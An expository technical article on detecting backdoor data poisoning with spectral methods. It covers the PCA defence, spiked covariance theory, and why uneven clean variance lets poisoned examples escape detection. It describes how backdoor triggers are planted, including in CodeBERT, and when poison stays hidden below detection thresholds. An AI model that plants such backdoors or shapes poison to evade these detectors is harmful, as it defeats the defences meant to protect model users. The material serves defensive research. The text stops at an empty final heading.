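# Spiked covariance models with anisotropic clean data, and whitening-based detection of poisoned training examples

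## Poisoned data, representations and the covariance spectrum

A spiked covariance model describes high-dimensional data whose variance follows a regular pattern in most directions, with extra variance in a few. Statisticians use it to work out when a weak structure in noisy data is strong enough to detect. In machine-learning security, that structure is a small group of training examples that an attacker has planted and that shift a neural network's internal activations in a common direction. Spectral detectors look for this direction among those with the largest variance. The search is harder when clean data vary more in some directions than in others, as they usually do. The usual remedy is whitening, which rescales the data to even out the clean data's variance.

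### The attack and the defender's position

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a trigger, such as one coloured pixel at a fixed position. The model behaves normally on other inputs. An attacker can install a backdoor by tampering only with the training data. For example, the attacker adds the pixel to some pictures of trucks, labels them "deer" and puts them in the training set. The network then learns to associate the pixel with the label "deer".

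Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, set out the threat model that later work has mostly kept. The attacker has the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but the user trains the network. A successful attack makes the network assign the target label to inputs with the trigger, without reducing its accuracy on clean inputs. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images, the trigger worked on 74% to nearly 100% of test images across their main attacks, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 92%. Models of program code seem no harder to attack. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1% of the training data of CodeBERT, a language model for code, and the attack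 succeeded every time with each of three kinds of trigger.

The defender has only the corrupted training set and a model trained on it. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) stress in *SPECTRE* that there is no clean validation data, which rules out several defences that need trusted examples to compare with suspicious ones or to retrain the model. The defender also doesn't know which label the attacker has targeted. Le and colleagues add that in practice the defender is unlikely to know how many examples are poisoned.

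Tran and colleagues applied their method directly to the images and found the signal too weak, because ordinary images differ from one another by far more than a single pixel. They had more success with representations, the vectors of activations that the trained network computes for each example at a chosen layer. They suggest that training amplifies a trigger that predicts the label on its own, because such a trigger is useful to the classifier. They offer this as intuition, with empirical support.

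The search also works on one label at a time, because the largest differences across the whole training set are between classes and would hide a few hundred poisoned examples. The examples labelled "deer" contain only two populations, a large one of real deer and a small one of trucks that all share the trigger pixel.

### Covariance in two dimensions

Suppose that a representation had just two coordinates, each with variance 5, and that the covariance between them was 3, so that examples high on one coordinate tend to be high on the other. The covariance matrix collects these numbers, variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

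Σ = [ 5 3 ; 3 5 ]

On a plot, the examples form an elliptical cloud tilted at 45 degrees. The eigenvectors of Σ are the axes of the ellipse, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. The long axis points along (1, 1) and has variance 8, and the short axis points along (1, −1) and has variance 2. The total variance is still 10, because rotating the axes only redistributes it.

The same method works with more coordinates. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. The top eigenvector is the v that maximizes this variance, and each later eigenvector maximizes it among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the data to these axes and keeps the first few. Johnstone traces PCA back to Karl Pearson in 1901 in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*.

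### The PCA defence

Tran and colleagues turned this into a detector, which Hayase and colleagues call the PCA defence. After training the network on the corrupted data, the defender takes each label in turn:

1. Compute the representation of every example with that label and subtract their mean.
2. Find the top eigenvector v of the covariance of these centred representations. (In practice one takes the top right singular vector of the data matrix, which is the same vector.)
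3. Score each example by the square of its projection on v.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisons.
5. Once every label has gone through these steps, retrain the network from a fresh random start on what remains.

The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin. With 250 poisons, the defender discards 375 examples, at least 125 of them clean, and the algorithm as written discards as many from labels that contain no poisons. The margin also assumes a bound on the number of poisons. Le and colleagues instead removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data. They found that the settings that studies of code models had adopted from earlier work were suboptimal in two thirds of the attack scenarios they tried.

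In the method's original test, one removal step left at most 7 poisons in the main attacks that used 500, and at most 57 in those that used 250. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, so even 57 remaining poisons were evidently too few to reinstall the backdoor.

The singular values that Tran and colleagues report for two of their attacks give an idea of why:

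| Examples with the target label | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean | 1194 | 1116 | 968 |
| Birds with poisoned planes | 1613 | 1207 | 1130 |
| Cats, clean | 1017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats with poisoned cars | 1884 | 1031 | 914 |

In both cases the old first value reappears in second place, slightly larger, and the old second value reappears in third. We would expect this pattern if the poison had added one new direction with a larger value than any clean direction.

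### What poison adds to the covariance

The new direction follows from a short calculation. Let π, the poison share, be the fraction of examples with the target label that are poisoned. Among these examples, suppose the clean ones have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the poisoned ones have mean μ + Δ and, for now, the same covariance. The mixture then has mean μ + πΔ.

Covariance measures spread around that common mean, and neither group is centred on it. The clean group sits at −πΔ from it, so its average squared deviation is Σ + π²ΔΔᵀ. The poisoned group sits at (1−π)Δ, which gives Σ + (1−π)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the two by their shares gives

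(1−π)(Σ + π²ΔΔᵀ) + π(Σ + (1−π)²ΔΔᵀ) = Σ + π(1−π)ΔΔᵀ,

because (1−π)π² + π(1−π)² is just π(1−π). The matrix ΔΔᵀ has variance in one direction only, the direction of Δ. Poison therefore leaves the clean covariance as it was and adds variance θ = π(1−π)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two means. The quantity θ is the spike strength.

Equal covariances are a convenience. If the poisoned group has its own covariance Σₚ, the result, which Tran and colleagues derive in their appendix, is

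(1−π)Σ + πΣₚ + π(1−π)ΔΔᵀ.

The extra change is π(Σₚ − Σ). When the poisoned examples cluster more tightly than the clean ones, this change is small because it lowers the variance in any direction by at most a fraction π. It can matter more when the poisoned examples are more spread out. For instance, an attacker who uses two triggers creates two poisoned clusters, and the spread between them becomes part of Σₚ. Some of the poison's variance then lies in a second direction, which a single eigenvector may miss.

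The weights are small in practice. One of the harder cases that Hayase and colleagues test has 125 poisons among 5,000 clean examples, which they describe as a ratio of 0.025. The poison share is 125/5,125 = 0.0244, so π(1−π) is 0.0238, and the poisoned mean has to lie about 6.5 units from the clean mean to add one unit of variance. While the share is small, doubling the number of poisons roughly doubles θ, but doubling the distance quadruples it, so θ is more sensitive to how strongly the network reacts to the trigger than to how many examples carry it.

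Tran and colleagues also prove that their scores separate the groups if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/π, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in every direction. With 125 poisons, this condition requires a distance of at least 15.7σ, which is large, though they did not try to tighten the constants. The bound σ² must cover the largest clean variance in any direction, including directions unrelated to the trigger, and this matters more for the later argument.

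### Why the sample spectrum spreads

The discussion so far has used the true covariance. A defender must estimate it from a sample, and sample eigenvalues differ from one another even when the true ones are all equal. Johnstone gives an example with ten observations of ten independent variables, each with variance 1. A typical sample has eigenvalues from 0.003 to 3.07, a thousandfold spread due entirely to chance.

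The reason is a selection effect. The sample variance along any direction fixed in advance approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. But the top eigenvector is chosen using the data, as the direction in which the sample varies most. When there are many dimensions and not many more samples than dimensions, some direction will always have a sample variance well above 1. Similarly, the bottom eigenvector is the direction in which the sample varies least, so its sample variance is well below 1.

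The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the extent of the spread when the number of dimensions and the number of samples grow together. The aspect ratio y is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, taken here to be at most 1. If every true variance is 1, the sample eigenvalues fill an interval called the bulk, from b₋ = (1−√y)² to b₊ = (1+√y)², with a density at t proportional to √((b₊−t)(t−b₋))/t. The bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25 with four samples per dimension, and from 0 to 4 with one. The representations that Hayase and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 have 4,096 dimensions, so 5,125 examples give y ≈ 0.80 and a bulk from about 0.01 to 3.59.

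A spike has to show itself against this background. If Σ is the identity, the mixture has a single unusual eigenvalue, ℓ = 1 + θ, and the rule is simple: its sample counterpart separates from the top of the bulk only when

ℓ > 1 + √y.

Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit Theorems for Sample Eigenvalues in a Generalized Spiked Population Model*, credit Baik and co-authors with discovering this transition for complex Gaussian data, and Baik and Silverstein with extending it to more general data. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, state the same threshold in terms of the added variance, θ > √y. The eigenvector matters even more to a detector than the eigenvalue, and it has the same threshold. If ℓ is at or below 1 + √y, the overlap between the top sample eigenvector and the true direction tends to zero (*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric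 Distributions*, 2026), so PCA scores computed in that regime are projections onto noise.

With 125 poisons, the threshold is 1.89, well inside the bulk, whose upper end is 3.59. The threshold can be this low because sampling noise also inflates the spike's own sample eigenvalue, so a true variance of 2 can produce a sample eigenvalue above 3.59. To exceed the threshold, the poisoned mean must lie more than about 6.1 clean standard deviations from the clean mean, far less than the 15.7 in the sufficient condition. However, just above the threshold the top eigenvector correlates only slightly with Δ, and ranking the examples well requires a stronger correlation.

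The standard derivation draws every sample from one Gaussian distribution with a spiked covariance, whereas poison shifts a few examples by the full Δ and leaves the rest unchanged. This difference does not affect the threshold. *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) gives the same limits for models that add a signal to the noise, as a shift in the mean does, and for models that rescale the noise. The transition is sharp only in the limit of infinite data. For a fixed number of samples, the probability of losing the direction rises as the noise grows, according to *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009).

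### Clean data with uneven variance

The discussion so far assumed that clean representations vary equally in every direction. The two-dimensional cloud from earlier, with variance 8 along its long axis and 2 along its short one, shows what goes wrong when they don't. Suppose we add 125 poisoned examples to 5,000 clean ones, shifted along the short axis so that they add θ = 4 to the variance there. The variances are now 8 and 6, so the top eigenvector is still the long axis, and the poisoned examples have ordinary scores on it. Yet the poisoned mean lies 13 units from the clean mean along the short axis, or about nine clean standard deviations, so the poison would be easy to see in that direction.

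Hayase and colleagues report that this happens in real networks. With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded on 63% of test images without a defence and on 83% after the PCA defence, which removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. They attribute the failure to the covariance of the clean data, whose largest variance far exceeds the variance along the direction that separates clean from poisoned data.

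In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer remained concerned after the rebuttal that nobody had tested whether benign outliers would trick the algorithm. Tran and colleagues did test one kind of extra clean variance: they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and planted poisoned cars in it. The defence removed every poisoned example in all eight runs. This is reassuring about one added source of variation when the trigger's signal is strong, but it provides little evidence about a weak signal among many large clean eigenvalues.

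Bandeira and colleagues give the same warning for data in general. They write that counting the eigenvalues above the Marchenko–Pastur edge is often too simple a test because the noise may have different variances in different directions, and they mention whitening as a possible correction where one can estimate the noise. Without that correction, the threshold 1 + √y does not apply. Bai and Yao replaced the identity with an arbitrary base covariance, and their threshold depends on the whole clean spectrum as well as on y.

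## Sample eigenvalues and eigenvectors for an arbitrary clean covariance

A defender can use the threshold 1 + √y to work out whether a spike will show, but not where its sample eigenvalue will lie or how closely the sample eigenvector will follow the poison's direction. Both can be calculated exactly in the limit of large data. We start with the simplest case, where the clean variances all equal 1, and then let them differ.

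### When every clean variance is 1

The eigenvalue limits come from Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, which appeared in its journal in 2006. Their population covariance has a fixed number of spikes, and every other eigenvalue equals 1. Each sample is a vector of independent entries with a finite fourth moment, multiplied by a square root of the population covariance, so the data need not be Gaussian. The dimension and the sample size grow together, with ratio y. A spike above 1 + √y then produces a sample eigenvalue that converges to

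ℓ + yℓ/(ℓ − 1).

A spike between 1 and 1 + √y produces a sample eigenvalue that converges to (1 + √y)², the upper edge of the bulk, where the largest sample eigenvalue would lie without any spike.

The second term is the inflation caused by sampling noise. In the earlier example with 125 poisons, where y is about 0.80, a spike of 2 gives a sample eigenvalue of 3.60, which is 80% too high and barely above the bulk. A spike of 5 gives 6.0, which is 20% too high.

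If y < 1, the same formula also gives the position of the sample eigenvalue that a small spike, ℓ < 1 − √y, produces below the bulk. If y > 1, a small spike has no effect on the limits. Poison adds variance, so it can't create a spike below 1 when every clean variance is 1.

Baik and Silverstein checked the limits by simulation with 1,000 dimensions, 2,000 samples and spikes at 0.1, 3 and 4. The predicted sample eigenvalues are 0.044, 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 0.044, 3.78 and 4.59, and data made from random signs gave 0.046, 3.76 and 4.67. With 100 dimensions and 200 samples, Gaussian data gave 0.040, 3.55 and 4.66, so the limits are useful even at that size.

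Paul (2007) studied the same model independently, for Gaussian data with fewer dimensions than samples, and added results on fluctuations and eigenvectors. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, restate his results and collect proofs that do not need Gaussian data. Around its limit, the sample eigenvalue of a single spike above the threshold is approximately normal. For Gaussian data its standard deviation is

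ℓ √( 2(1 − y/(ℓ−1)²) / n ),

where n is the number of samples. For the simulated spike of 4 this comes to 0.12, so the observed 4.59 lies within one standard deviation of 4.67.

The eigenvector result matters more to a detector. The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the sample eigenvector and the population eigenvector, and above the threshold it converges to

(1 − y/(ℓ−1)²) / (1 + y/(ℓ−1)).

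With y = 0.80 and 125 poisons, a poisoned mean 6.5 clean standard deviations from the clean mean produces a spike of 2 and a squared overlap of 0.11, so the sample eigenvector is nearly useless as an estimate of the true direction. Doubling the distance to 13 standard deviations produces a spike of 5 and a squared overlap of 0.79, which makes the estimate good. *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* (Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues, 2015) describes the sample eigenvector as lying close to the surface of a cone around the true direction. The angle between the eigenvector and the true direction converges to a nonzero value as the data grow.

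Bloemendal and colleagues cover a model that fits poisoned data directly, in which each sample is noise plus a fixed vector times a random coefficient with mean 0 and variance 1. For a poisoned class with identity clean covariance, the fixed vector is √(π(1−π)) Δ. With 125 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples, the coefficient is about 6.3 for a poisoned example and −0.16 for a clean one. They show that subtracting the sample mean, as the PCA defence does, leaves the limiting behaviour unchanged. Their theorems require the coefficient's moments to stay bounded as the data grow, which holds for a fixed poison share but not for one that shrinks towards zero. In this example, the coefficient's fourth moment is about 39, against 3 for a Gaussian variable, so the eigenvalues and eigenvectors may approach their limits more slowly than Gaussian simulations suggest.

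With finite data, the threshold is a narrow zone instead of a single value. Bloemendal and colleagues put the zone's width at order K^(−1/3), where K is the smaller of the dimension and the sample size, and the spike strength θ is divided by √y so that the threshold is 1. For 4,096 dimensions and at least as many samples, the width is 1/16, or about 6%, up to a constant factor.

### The spike map for uneven clean variance

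Bai and Yao (preprint 2008, published 2012) keep a fixed number of spikes but let the other population eigenvalues differ from one another, as long as their distribution approaches a limit H, the base spectrum. A spike is any population eigenvalue outside the support of H, the set of values where base eigenvalues accumulate. It can lie above or below all the base eigenvalues, or in a gap between two groups of them.

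The spike map gives the limiting sample eigenvalue:

ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + yℓ ∫ t/(ℓ − t) dH(t).

The integral is an average over the base variances t. Base variances smaller than ℓ raise the sample eigenvalue, and larger ones lower it. Those close to ℓ have the largest effect because ℓ − t is in the denominator. When all base variances equal 1, the formula reduces to ℓ + yℓ/(ℓ − 1), as before.

Whether the sample eigenvalue separates depends on the slope of this map,

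ψ′(ℓ) = 1 − y ∫ t²/(ℓ − t)² dH(t).

Bai and Yao call a spike ℓ distant if ψ′(ℓ) > 0 and close if ψ′(ℓ) ≤ 0. The sample eigenvalue of a distant spike converges to ψ(ℓ), which lies outside the sample bulk. It also keeps its place in the ordering, so if 400 population eigenvalues exceed the spike, then for large samples 400 sample eigenvalues exceed the spike's sample eigenvalue. When the base covariance is the identity, ψ′(ℓ) = 1 − y/(ℓ−1)², which is positive when ℓ differs from 1 by more than √y. This gives the familiar thresholds 1 ± √y.

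The slope tends to minus infinity near the base eigenvalues, so any spike near enough to them is close. A close spike lies in a gap in the base spectrum. If the sample spectrum still has a corresponding gap, the spike's sample eigenvalue moves to the nearest edge of that gap. If sampling noise has closed the gap, the eigenvalue ends up inside the bulk, at the position that matches its rank.

Ding (2017), in *Asymptotics of empirical eigen-structure for high dimensional sample covariance matrices*, works through an example with base eigenvalues spread evenly from 1 to 3 and y = 0.5. The slope turns positive at about 3.98, a margin of nearly one unit above the largest base eigenvalue. The sample bulk extends up to 6.39, and a spike at 8 produces a sample eigenvalue of 9.38, well above the bulk.

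A fixed number of spikes does not change H, so well-separated spikes do not affect each other's limits. For example, an unrelated clean spike at 100 would not raise the threshold for a poison spike at 8 or move the poison spike's sample eigenvalue from 9.38, but it would rank first.

### Where the map comes from

The formula follows from a calculation that replaces the full covariance matrix with one whose size is the number of spikes. Bai and Yao assume that the spiked coordinates and the base coordinates form separate blocks of the population covariance. Splitting the sample covariance S the same way gives a small block S₁₁ for the spiked coordinates, a large block S₂₂ for the base, and blocks S₁₂ and S₂₁ of sample covariances between the two. The determinant then factorizes:

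det(λI − S) = det(λI − S₂₂) · det(λI − K(λ)), where K(λ) = S₁₁ + S₁₂(λI − S₂₂)⁻¹S₂₁.

If λ is not an eigenvalue of the base block, it is an eigenvalue of S exactly when the small determinant is zero. With one spike, K(λ) is a single number.

That number is easy to approximate. It averages products of the spiked coordinate over the samples, with weights that depend only on the base coordinates. Because the two sets of coordinates are independent, the average settles down, and K(λ) approaches −λ m(λ) ℓ. Here m(λ) is the Stieltjes transform of the base, which in the limit is the average of 1/(μ − λ) over the eigenvalues μ of the n × n matrix of inner products between samples, divided by n. Setting λ equal to K(λ) gives

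m(λ) = −1/ℓ.

The general Marchenko–Pastur theorem gives an explicit inverse for m, with m(λ) = s at λ = −1/s + y ∫ t/(1 + ts) dH(t). Setting s = −1/ℓ gives λ = ψ(ℓ).

Johnstone and Yang derive the eigenvalue limit this way for the identity base. Bai and Yao use the determinant for the fluctuations and obtain the limits by counting eigenvalues. Their counting argument relies on a lemma of Silverstein and Choi and the exact separation theorem of Bai and Silverstein. By the lemma, the gaps in the sample spectrum are the images under ψ of the regions where ψ′ is positive. By the theorem, once the sample is large enough, no sample eigenvalues lie in the interior of a gap, and the number above the gap equals the number of population eigenvalues above the matching population gap.

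We can locate the sample eigenvalues of a distant spike ℓ using two short intervals that contain no population eigenvalues, one just above ℓ and one just below. The map ψ sends each interval to a gap in the sample spectrum. Exact separation fixes how many sample eigenvalues lie above each gap, and the two counts differ by the multiplicity of the spike, so the spike's sample eigenvalues lie between the gaps. As both intervals move towards ℓ, these eigenvalues are forced to converge to ψ(ℓ).

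The determinant also gives the fluctuations, which shrink as 1/√n. If several spikes coincide, their sample eigenvalues share a limit but fluctuate together, and the limiting distribution is generally not Gaussian.

### Three levels of clean variance

The worked example in Bai and Yao has y = 0.3 and a base spectrum with a third of its eigenvalues at each of 1, 4 and 10. The spike map becomes

ψ(ℓ) = ℓ + 0.1ℓ [ 1/(ℓ−1) + 4/(ℓ−4) + 10/(ℓ−10) ].

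The slope of ψ is positive for ℓ between 0 and 0.63, between 1.40 and 2.57, and above 13.19. The values of ψ at the nonzero ends of these intervals are the edges of the sample bulk, which has one band from 0.32 to 1.37 and another from 1.67 to 18.00. The first band comes from the base eigenvalues at 1, and the second comes from those at 4 and 10, which sampling noise merges.

Bai and Yao add a spike at 15 with multiplicity three and spikes at 6, 2 and 0.5 with multiplicity two. For the spike at 15 the bracket is 0.071 + 0.364 + 2 = 2.435, so the limit is 15 + 1.5 × 2.435 = 18.65. Most of the upward push comes from the base variance of 10. With 600 base dimensions, the full results are:

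| Spike ℓ | Slope ψ′(ℓ) | Limit of the sample eigenvalue | Ranks among 609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.59 | 18.65, above the bulk | 1–3 |
| 6 | −0.03 | inside the upper band | 204–205 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.55, between the bands | 406–407 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29, below the bulk | 608–609 |

The minus sign on the slope at 0.5 in the preprint's table is a misprint, since the formula gives +0.36 and the text lists 0.5 among the distant spikes.

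The spike at 6 narrowly fails to be distant. The slope there is −0.03, so the formula value, ψ(6) = 5.82, does not give the limit of any sample eigenvalue. The slope is negative everywhere between 4 and 10, slightly around 6 and steeply near either end, so the gap between 4 and 10 has no counterpart in the sample spectrum. The example's ratio implies 2,000 samples. By the same formula, about 2,060 would make the spike at 6 distant, but the resulting gap would be too narrow to find in real data.

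### Isolated but not at the top

In this example, the spike at 2 has empty space on both sides, yet more than 400 sample eigenvalues are larger. Suppose that 40 poisoned examples among the 2,000 (2%) created it. To raise the variance from 1 to 2 in one direction, their mean must be about 7.1 clean standard deviations from the clean mean. The PCA defence uses only the top eigenvector. If this is the only spike, that eigenvector belongs to the clean bulk, and by Ding's bounds its squared component along the poison's direction is of order 1/n. The poisoned examples' scores therefore shift by at most a few tenths of a unit, while the clean scores have a standard deviation of about 3.

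A stronger attack can be harder to detect from the eigenvalues. As the poisoned mean moves away along a direction of clean variance 1, the spike rises from 1. Its sample eigenvalue separates from the lower band when the spike reaches 1.40, at a distance of about 4.5 standard deviations, and joins the upper band when the spike reaches 2.57, at about 9. The spike then has no separate sample eigenvalue until it reaches 13.19, at about 25 standard deviations, when one emerges above the upper band. The poisoned examples do not become less unusual over this range, but the clean variances in other directions are similar in size to the spike. Whitening removes this difficulty by making the clean covariance the identity.

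Ding gives a similar case with a wider gap. Half the base eigenvalues are at 18 and half at 1, with spikes at 35 and 4 and y = 0.5. The spike at 35 produces a sample eigenvalue of 44.5, above the bulk's upper edge of 40.8. The spike at 4 produces a sample eigenvalue of 3.05, in a gap that runs from about 1.8 to 4.8. He applies this to factor models of stock returns, in which a few common factors drive many prices. A standard estimator assumes that the factors correspond to the largest eigenvalues. In his simulation, a version that also used the factor whose eigenvalue lies in the inner gap estimated the covariance with less error. A poison detector could likewise benefit from examining isolated eigenvalues of any rank, although it would still have to distinguish poison from clean structure.

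The direction of Δ matters as well as its length. So far the poison has changed the variance along a single eigenvector of the clean covariance. If Δ instead has components along clean directions with different variances, the new population eigenvalues solve

1 = θ Σⱼ uⱼ²/(ℓ − λⱼ),

where λⱼ are the clean eigenvalues and uⱼ are the components of the unit vector along Δ. This is the standard equation for adding one direction of variance to a matrix. In the three-level example, spread Δ evenly over all the base directions and keep θ = 1. The equation then has three solutions, at about 1.29, 4.35 and 10.37. All are close spikes, so the same spike strength that gave an isolated eigenvalue at 1.55 now gives none.

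With θ = 15 and the same even spread, the solutions are about 2.15, 6.87 and 21.0. The largest is well above 13.19, and the squared overlap between its population eigenvector and Δ is 0.93. The PCA defence works in this situation, where the added variance exceeds every clean variance by a clear margin and nearly all of it goes into one eigenvector.

Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, note that with an identity base the threshold disappears when the sample size grows much faster than the dimension, and each sample eigenvalue converges to its population value. For a general base, the spike map also approaches ψ(ℓ) = ℓ in this regime. But two thirds of the base eigenvalues are still larger than the spike at 2, so a defender with unlimited data would find the spike's eigenvalue at exactly 2 while the top eigenvector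 remained a clean one.

### How closely the eigenvector follows the spike

Suppose that the defender does pick the right sample eigenvalue. The accuracy of its eigenvector depends on the same two quantities as before. Ding derives the squared overlap for a general base, mainly for spikes on the right-hand side of a band, and Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Asymptotic Properties of the Extreme Eigenvectors*, derive it for any distant spike. In terms of the spike map, both results are

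squared overlap → ℓψ′(ℓ)/ψ(ℓ).

For an identity base, ψ(ℓ)/ℓ is 1 + y/(ℓ−1) and ψ′(ℓ) is 1 − y/(ℓ−1)², so the ratio ℓψ′(ℓ)/ψ(ℓ) is Paul's formula. For the spike at 15 in the three-level example, the ratio is 15 × 0.586/18.65 ≈ 0.47, which corresponds to an angle of about 47 degrees. When a spike has multiplicity greater than one, as this one does, the overlap is with the whole space of directions that share the eigenvalue.

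The block calculation shows where the rest of the eigenvector goes. Johnstone and Yang split a sample eigenvector into a part u in the spiked coordinates and a part v in the base coordinates. The eigenvalue equation requires

v = (λI − S₂₂)⁻¹ S₂₁ u.

The entries of S₂₁ are chance correlations between spiked and base coordinates. Each is small, but there is one for every base dimension, and the inverse magnifies those for base directions with sample variance near λ. The overlap is reduced by the squared length of v.

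From a formula that Ding uses in estimating covariance matrices, one can work out how the lost part divides among the clean directions. On average, a base direction with variance t receives a squared component of t ℓ² / (n ψ(ℓ)(ℓ − t)²). For the two most useful spikes in the example, the sample eigenvector divides as follows:

| Spike ℓ | Along the spike | Variance-1 directions | Variance-4 directions | Variance-10 directions |
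|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

For the spike at 15, the top sample eigenvector lies as much in the high-variance clean directions as in the spike. If a defender scores examples by their projection onto this eigenvector, the distance between the poisoned and clean means shrinks to 69% (√0.47) of its true length, and clean examples with large values in the variance-10 directions also score high.

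The lower-ranked spike is estimated almost as well, and in Ding's two-level example it is estimated better. The formula gives 0.57 for the top spike at 35 and 0.73 for the spike at 4. An eigenvector's rank is therefore a poor guide to how much information it carries about its spike. Uneven clean variance reduces the overlap somewhat. With y = 0.3, a spike of 2 would have a squared overlap of 0.54 if the base were the identity, instead of 0.44. But this loss of accuracy harms the PCA defence far less than the spike's eigenvector no longer ranking first.

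Sample eigenvalues are also inaccurate estimates of the population variance along their own eigenvectors. Ding shows that the population variance along the sample eigenvector of a spike converges to ℓ²/ψ(ℓ). For the spike at 15, this limit is 12.1, but the sample variance in that direction is 18.65 because the eigenvector fits the noise in the sample. For the spike at 2, the sample variance is instead too low, at 1.55 compared with a population variance of 2.58.

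Two spikes of similar size cause a separate difficulty. According to Paul's results for Gaussian data and an identity base, the eigenvector of a spike ℓ₁ picks up a random component along the direction of another spike ℓ₂, with standard deviation

√( ℓ₁ℓ₂ / (n ψ′(ℓ₁)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)²) ),

relative to the part of the eigenvector that lies in the spiked directions. Take a poison spike at 5, with 5,125 examples and y = 0.80. A clean spike at 10 contributes a component of about 0.02, which is negligible, but a clean spike at 5.5 contributes about 0.15. As the two values approach each other the formula breaks down, since the sample then gives no way to tell the directions apart. Pu and colleagues accordingly require distinct spikes to differ by a fixed proportion.

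In practice, one observes a sample eigenvalue and must estimate ℓ from it. Ding suggests estimating the base spectrum with existing methods, inverting the map to recover ℓ, and putting the result into the overlap formula. Pu and colleagues estimate m(λ) from the other sample eigenvalues, which is more direct because ℓ = −1/m(λ). A defender could use either method to judge how far to trust an isolated eigenvector before using it to score examples.

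### What the theorems assume

The original theorem in Bai and Yao needs the population eigenvalues to stay bounded, the number of spikes to be fixed, and the other eigenvalues to converge to the support of H. It also needs independent, identically distributed entries with finite fourth moments, and the block structure that separates spiked from base coordinates.

For Gaussian data, assuming a block structure does not lose generality, because one can rotate the axes to the eigenvectors of the covariance, and uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent. In other data, uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on one another. Jiang and Bai (2018), in *Generalized Four Moment Theorem and an Application to CLT for Spiked Eigenvalues*, point out that the block assumption then requires spiked and base variance to come from independent variables, which they consider hard to satisfy in large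 modern datasets. They remove the assumption and obtain the same eigenvalue limits.

Under the block-structure assumption, the spread of a sample eigenvalue can depend on the fourth moment of the data. Jiang and Bai find that this dependence disappears if each spike direction draws on many underlying variables and none dominates. They also let spikes grow without bound and replace the requirement of a finite fourth moment with a slightly weaker condition on how often extreme values occur. Pu and colleagues relax the same assumptions for eigenvectors and find that a spike's squared overlap tends to 1 as the spike grows without bound.

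Jiang and Bai add a practical recommendation. The actual ratio of dimension to sample size and the actual base eigenvalues may approach their limits slowly, so they put the finite values into the map:

ψₙ(ℓ) = ℓ + (ℓ/n) Σⱼ λⱼ/(ℓ − λⱼ),

where the sum runs over the base eigenvalues. Anyone who has an estimate of the clean spectrum can compute this directly, without choosing a limiting distribution.

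Neural representations may violate the remaining assumptions. All these papers treat a sample as a linear transformation of independent variables, whereas a trained network computes its representations nonlinearly. The samples are also not quite independent, because the network was trained on the same examples that the defender analyses. A fixed number of spikes above a base with a sharp upper edge only roughly describes a power-law spectrum, whose largest eigenvalues thin out gradually. The limits are therefore best used as a guide to which poisons a spectral method could find, and they need to be checked on actual representations.

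### Far more dimensions than samples

The results so far assume that the dimension and sample size grow in proportion. A defender with only 100 examples of a class in 4,096 dimensions has y ≈ 41, and a different limit may suit this case better. Seo (2026), in *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix*, lets the dimension grow like the sample size raised to a power greater than 1, so y goes to infinity. Bloemendal and colleagues had covered this regime for an identity base, and Ding had covered a general base with a fixed ratio. Seo combines the two settings and obtains limits for both eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

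A spike now has to be of order √y to separate from the bulk. The constant depends on the clean spectrum. When ℓ is much larger than every base variance, the condition ψ′(ℓ) > 0 becomes approximately

ℓ > √( y ∫ t² dH(t) ),

so the mean square of the clean variances sets the threshold, and a minority of high-variance directions can dominate it. In the three-level example the mean square is 39, although the mean variance is only 5.

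Seo also shows that the nonzero sample eigenvalues of the base form a single band if the base variances stay between fixed positive bounds. The inner gaps of the earlier examples then close, so a poison spike produces a separate eigenvalue only at the top of the spectrum, and only if it exceeds the threshold.

Even above the threshold, the sample eigenvector is a poor estimate of the spike direction. For a spike of order √y, the squared overlap is only of order 1/√y. For example, at y = 100 with an identity base, the threshold is 11, and Paul's formula gives a squared overlap of 0.125 for a spike of 21, whose added variance is twice the minimum. To reach a squared overlap of one half, the poison has to add about 100 units of variance, which is of order y. With so few samples, a defender may see a clearly separated top eigenvalue whose eigenvector still lies mostly in clean directions.

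## How a power-law clean spectrum hides poison

The worked examples so far used clean variances that took a few well-separated values. In measured representations, the covariance eigenvalues instead fall gradually over hundreds of ranks, with the jth largest roughly proportional to j^(−a) for some decay exponent a. Such a spectrum has no sharp upper edge above which a poison spike would stand out, and the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues shrink as j grows.

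### Spectra measured in vision models

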